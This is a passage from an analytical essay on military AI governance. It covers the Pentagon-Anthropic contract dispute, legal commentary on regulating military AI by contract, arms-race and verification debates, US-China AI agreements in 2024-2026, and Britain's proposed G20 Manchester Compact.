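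The dispute also did not cover uses like the analyst's in the worked example. Neither of Anthropic's two limits would have stopped the analyst, because a human approves each strike. Rosen (2026), in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, describes a similar gap in the law. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires rigorous testing before deployment, but armed forces already use AI to generate targets in Gaza, Ukraine, Iran and elsewhere, with systems that fall below the directive's threshold. She writes that neither policy nor law has dealt properly with what this means for civilians. She also notes that neither company's agreement prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners.

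### What the legal commentators concluded

The lawyers and policy scholars who wrote about the dispute mostly agreed that contracts are a poor way to govern military AI. Rosen wrote that they are "not a substitute for governance frameworks". Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, called the American approach "regulation by contract" and explained why it fails. A contract binds only the parties that sign it. If the government breaks a term, the company usually has to seek a remedy after the government has already used the model in the way the company objected to. Cancelling the contract also comes too late, and may not be possible. The Washington Post reported that the administration would have used its legal powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

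Tillipman thought that technical controls might protect better than contract terms, because they can stop a use as it happens. OpenAI says it keeps such controls over its military deployment. But nobody has settled what happens if the controls block something that "any lawful use" permits. In his memo, Hegseth told the department to use models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications.

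In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic to the Pentagon's argument, though not to its threats. He is a law professor at the University of Minnesota, an editor at Lawfare and a nonresident fellow at the Brookings Institution. Nobody, he argued, would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military a fighter jet and then decide which missions it could fly. He accepted that a company may refuse to sell, but argued that the government will then get AI without that company's limits from someone else. In his view, only rules set by legislation survive a change of supplier or president.

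None of these three proposed putting military AI on the agenda of the AI safety summits. Rosen wanted better policy in the United States and allied countries, and Tillipman and Rozenshtein wanted Congress to act. Their work is evidence of a gap in national rules. An international declaration might have made that gap more embarrassing but would not have filled it, since Britain, the host of the Bletchley summit, could not have written American procurement law.

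### How much the existing rules already cover

Defenders of separation can reply that the law of war already covers military AI. Rosen calls the view that existing humanitarian law is enough for lethal autonomous weapons "largely correct", because AI does not change what states owe under the law. But she objects to relying on that law alone. Much intelligence work happens outside armed conflict, where human rights law sets stricter standards, and many military AI tools have no direct connection to killing. Investigators may also be unable to tell whether software contributed to an unlawful strike, because an AI-assisted strike may look exactly like any other from outside.

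I think this reply is more convincing about who is responsible for harm than about how to prevent it. If an officer bombs a civilian convoy on a model's advice, the law on the officer's duties is reasonably clear. It gives much less guidance on how low a model's error rate must be before an army may rely on it.

Another reply is that civilian safety work helps military buyers too, since an army also needs a model that behaves predictably. The Anthropic dispute offers some support for this. In an email to the Pentagon in January 2026, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said its proposed limits came from its understanding of its models' capabilities and "failure modes", which a military customer needed to know about. But safety testing helps a military buyer only if the buyer gets the results and acts on them, and the Pentagon was free to disregard what Anthropic had learned. Tillipman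 notes that Hegseth's January memo treated moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", alignment being how reliably a model does what people intend.

The Atlantic Council paper contains the most interesting reply, although it addresses complacency among defence officials. It argues that military exemptions from civil AI law are "porous" at best because the technology is dual-use. Civil rules can change which products companies offer, and therefore which ones armed forces can buy. Courts may interpret those rules in ways that restrict what defence agencies can do. Compliance can also make military systems costlier or riskier to develop.

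If that is right, the civilian summits were more relevant to armed forces than their agendas implied, and a good civilian rule might improve military AI without separate negotiations. But the paper treats these effects mostly as a danger to defence, and recommends that national security officials join the civil debate to protect their interests. Megivern also argues for including both groups, but for nearly the opposite reason.

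Military rules also influence civilian ones. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) notes that the Pentagon is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, so its contract terms can become de facto rules elsewhere. Tillipman reports that by March 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the civilian government, had already drafted a clause extending the "any lawful" standard to civilian contracts. Under the draft, a company could not sell a civilian agency a model that refuses requests because of the company's own policies.

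## Arms races, verification and proposals to link the two tracks

The case for separate forums depends on the United States and China being able to reach agreements on civilian AI while they compete in military AI. Critics doubt that this can last, because each country will suspect that the other's civilian models are strengthening its armed forces. How justified that doubt is depends on how intense the competition is and whether either country could check what the other was doing.

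### Is it an arms race?

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. Suppose China builds an AI system to direct its missile defences, wanting only to protect its cities. American planners notice that a country with good enough defences could strike first and shoot down most of the missiles fired in retaliation. They order more missiles, and China ends up less safe than before, although neither country wanted a war. AI makes this worse because planners can count launchers on a satellite photograph but can't see how good the software is, so they have reason to assume the worst.

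Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security, thinks "arms race" is the wrong name for military competition in AI. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses the term as political scientists usually do, for rivals who raise their military spending unusually fast. Scharre argues that AI doesn't fit this definition because it accounts for only about 1% of the American defence budget. He sees a competition to adopt AI instead. Much of the technology comes from commercial companies and is widely available, so the advantage goes to whichever armed force learns to use it well.

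The budget share is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies pay for most of the development of frontier models and none of that money appears in a defence budget. Even the Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was small compared with the cost of developing such models. A Chinese planner judging American military potential would look at the whole industry, so a security dilemma could be severe even while military spending on AI stays low.

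Scharre doesn't think the situation is safe either. He worries that armed forces will cut testing short to get systems into service before their rivals, and that machines will react to each other faster than people can intervene. He compares the second risk to the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down and back up within minutes. Exchanges can halt trading when that happens, but no outside authority can halt fighting between two armies. He thinks outright bans on military AI are unlikely because the technology is too general and too useful for states to give up.

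Narrower limits might work. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (CNAS, 2022), Scharre and Megan Lamberth concluded from the history of arms control that success depends on whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work. States are more likely to want a limit when a weapon seems horrific or destabilising and has little military value. The limit is more likely to work if the rule is clear, few countries have to agree, and each can comply and check that others do. States that intend to comply may still fail to. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany held back from bombing each other's cities, but in August 1940 German crews who had lost their way hit London, and Britain bombed Berlin in reply.

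By these standards, a rule that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons has good prospects. The rule is clear, only a few countries need to follow it, and leaders would gain little by handing the decision to AI. A rule against AI in targeting has much worse prospects, because armies value the technology and there is no agreement on where advice ends and a decision begins.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, are more suspicious of the idea of a race. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that AI companies and some AI safety groups use talk of a race with China to justify weaker safety standards.

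Their argument starts with how engineers assess dangerous machinery. Society decides how much risk it will accept, and engineers then test whether a particular system, used for a particular job, stays within that limit. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the routine risks of living. The strictest of the standard safety levels for critical equipment allows at most one failure for every 10,000 times the equipment is called on to work. The AI companies' frameworks that the paper criticises aim instead to show that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but they set no numerical limit and don't define exactly what counts as one.

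The companies also favour general tests of what a model can do. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with aviation, where regulators certify a specific aircraft design, never a "generic" vehicle. A model that solves puzzles well may still be bad at finding targets. Khlaaf and Myers West include Britain's AI Security Institute among the bodies that take the general approach. This is a problem for proposals to merge the forums, because if they are right, extending the AI safety summits' methods to armed forces could lead to unsafe military systems being approved.

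But they don't think separation protects anyone. Military and civilian safety standards influence each other, so a lower standard in one field can spread to the other. Commercial and military models also share suppliers and components, so an attacker who tampers with a commercial model may reach a military one.

The paper relies on history and definitions and does not measure how far any standard has fallen. Its evidence on motive is mostly rhetoric, such as Vice President JD Vance's remark at the 2025 Paris summit that the AI future won't be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Hegseth's January memo supports the argument better, because in it he instructed a whole department to favor speed.

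Scharre would probably agree with much of this, since he also fears that haste will weaken testing. The disagreement is over how much of the pressure to move quickly is real. If the race is largely a story that suits the companies, the United States could insist on stricter testing and lose little. But if adopting AI first brings real advantages, some pressure will remain even after everyone stops talking about a race, and each government will want proof that its rival is being equally careful.

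### What an inspector could learn from a data centre

That proof is hard to get, though dual use alone doesn't explain why. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe note that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree. States have still managed to limit rockets, warships and aircraft, all of which have civilian counterparts. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the prospects for agreement depend on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and on how deeply the technology is embedded in both the armed forces and the civilian economy.

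Inspectors have to look more closely to detect cheating when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and a close look reveals other secrets when the technology is deeply embedded. A battleship is easy to distinguish from a ferry, so a treaty can limit battleships without anyone going aboard. Uranium enrichment is harder to verify because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. But enrichment happens at a few dedicated plants, where inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces. Verification is hardest when a technology is both hard to distinguish and found everywhere, because any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would reveal more than states are willing to accept.

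AI has that combination. Suppose the United States and China agree to train frontier models only for civilian use. A company in one country trains a single model in its data centre that it will sell to hospitals and also adapt for the army. The other country sends inspectors, and the table shows what they might learn at each level of access.

| What the inspectors can examine | What they could detect | What their visit would expose |
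|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity use | A large data centre is running | Very little that was secret |
| Records of how much computing each job used | A training run of a certain size | How fast the company is progressing |
| Training data and test results | Military material, such as drone footage labelled for targeting | What the army's sensors can see, and which targets interest it |
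| The model itself | How well it performs military tasks | Potentially everything, since an inspector who copied the model could take it home |

Only the lower two rows provide much information about purpose, and those are the ones a government would refuse. Even full access might not be enough. Suppose the main training run used 100,000 chips for 90 days, and the army then adapted the model on 1,000 chips in two days. The military part would take about 1/4,500 of the computing, and the army could do it at a base that the inspectors never visit. The inspectors could then find only civilian work at the main data centre and miss the violation.

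An agreement could avoid this problem by limiting every training run above a certain size, whatever the model is for. Inspectors would then need only the records in the second row, which are much less sensitive. Scharre and Lamberth likewise suggest limiting things that outsiders can observe, including access to computing hardware. Other CNAS researchers proposed in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that manufacturers build security features into advanced chips, partly to help verify future agreements. China might not trust such features in American chips, and older chips would lack them.

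A limit on how powerful AI models may become only works if it also covers military data centres. Otherwise a government could move a prohibited training run to a military base and classify it as defence work. A purely civilian limit would therefore be harder to verify than one covering both uses. This is a better argument for joining the two tracks than the complaint that the summits ignored an important subject. It has little force for agreements that need no inspection, such as those on sharing ways to test models, and the AI safety summits have mostly produced agreements of that kind.

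### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese experts were discussing military AI before the AI safety summits began. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together experts from both countries, including former officials, to discuss AI and national security. The participants can talk freely because they can't commit their governments to anything. The talks produced a shared glossary of AI terms, published in 2024. Shared definitions are useful because people who mean different things by "human control" can sign the same sentence and later accuse each other of breaking it.

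The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to American technology restrictions. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement fits the Scharre and Lamberth conditions well except for verification, because neither country can inspect the other's nuclear command. It may hold anyway, because both countries have their own reasons to keep humans in control of that decision.

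The leaders of the United States and China took up AI again at their May 2026 summit in Beijing, where they agreed to hold talks on AI safety protocols. To Vima reported that the agreement also showed how fiercely the two countries were competing. The leaders also planned a trade board, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, its focus on "non-sensitive goods" leaves AI and military technology "outside the room".

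When Xi visited Washington in September, the governments set up a regular AI dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. People's Daily Online's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists these as the seventh outcome. Separately, after the list, it reports that the two militaries promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. So even in bilateral talks, the two governments kept AI incidents and military crises apart. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

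Both arrangements are confidence-building measures, steps short of arms control meant to reduce mistrust and accidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries would share testing methods through the dialogue and use the channel for direct alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. If a military model caused an incident, an official might not know whether to use the AI channel or the military one, or might decide that the incident was too secret for either.

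The latest outcome comes from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the interview, in which he said the agreement covered "any military decisions" but also described it as meaning that "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The broader version could affect almost every use of AI in war, while the narrower one would not restrict a drone that picks its own targets after a general has ordered the attack.

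China's official account is vaguer still. *Xi meets Trump* (Xiong, 2026), the report by the state news agency Xinhua, says that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The report does not mention military decisions or an agreement about them. Xi's words are compatible with what Bessent described, but they don't confirm it. Neither account mentions a session of the AI dialogue, which was due to meet that month.

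The meeting's outcome was the opposite of what Darren Jones had expected in 2023, when he saw little hope of agreement on military AI and more hope of agreement on civilian AI. On the day Trump reportedly accepted a military principle in private, he told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That week his administration also further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers could rent in overseas data centres. Bessent argued that competition would not affect the military agreement. He may be right, since a promise to involve a human is easy to make and no one can check it.

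CNAS researchers have argued that agreements with China on AI should rest on verification rather than trust. None of the results so far would meet that standard. An incident channel comes closest, because each government would notice if the other never used it. Rivals have shown that they can agree on both civilian and military AI while they compete, but they have not yet tried an agreement that requires either side to give up much or accept inspections.

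### Between merger and separation

Of the proposals to link the two tracks, SIPRI's call for international organisations to coordinate better would require the least from governments. For example, a safety institute that found a model misidentifying people in poor light could send the result to officials preparing a REAIM summit. The organisations could do some of this on their own initiative, but the states that set their mandates would have to tolerate it. A government that disliked the exchange could object that it went beyond the mandate of the UN's new civilian bodies. Coordination would not cover classified uses, because outsiders would have no findings to pass on, and it would not oblige an army to act on the findings it received.

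In 2025, Perry World House, a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, published a far more ambitious proposal for an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, this would try to change the properties that make AI hard to govern instead of working around them. If companies trained military models in separate buildings and on separate chips, inspectors could visit the civilian sites without learning military secrets.

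A cartel works only if the main suppliers join. For AI, those would probably include American and Chinese developers and the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Their governments would have to give up military use of commercial models, which armed forces want precisely because companies have already paid to develop them. Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" suggests that the Pentagon would resist. The arrangement could not recall models already published for anyone to download and adapt. It also would not govern how armies use military models, so governments would still need something like REAIM.

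Middle powers could instead link the two tracks. South Korea, which has hosted summits in both series, is the obvious candidate. Such a government could put the same officials on both delegations, or ask safety institutes to test a few models on military tasks and share what they learn. It would need only its own ministries and some willing partners to begin. South Korea and the Netherlands also have some leverage through their chip industries, though using it would risk a quarrel with Washington or Beijing. Without that leverage, the link would not cover the systems that the two largest military powers build for themselves. It might still help smaller armed forces, which buy many of their systems from abroad and can't test them alone.

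### Whether the Manchester Compact covers defence

Britain, which started the AI safety summits, will have another chance to decide how much such talks should cover when it takes over the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. It wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should stay "out of the hands of bad actors".

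The announcement does not mention armed forces, weapons or military uses, and the only defences it discusses are against cyberattacks. As at Bletchley, the gap comes from how the government framed the subject, and nothing in the text excludes the military outright. The central principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", has no exception for military systems. The practical guardrails are narrower because they mostly place duties on developers. If an army misuses a model or relies on it too heavily, the developer may never find out and so have nothing to report.

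Prime Minister Andy Burnham used his first UN speech, in September 2026, to announce both an AI defence partnership with the United States and the push for global rules at the G20 (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, describe military AI as a priority that the new government has "doubled down" on. The Compact could easily include some of the guardrails Cole and Wilkinson want, at least for British forces, but adding them might make the text harder for other members to accept.

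The G20 normally works by consensus, so the United States, China and Russia would all have to agree. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead on preventing loss of control but needs American and Chinese support. China looks easier to persuade of the central principle, because Xi used almost the same words in Shenzhen. Trump objects to global rules as such, and leaving out defence would not change that. If he accepted a short statement on human control, Britain could ask him and Xi to include the military commitment that Bessent says they have already made. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December, which should show whether "AI systems" includes military ones.
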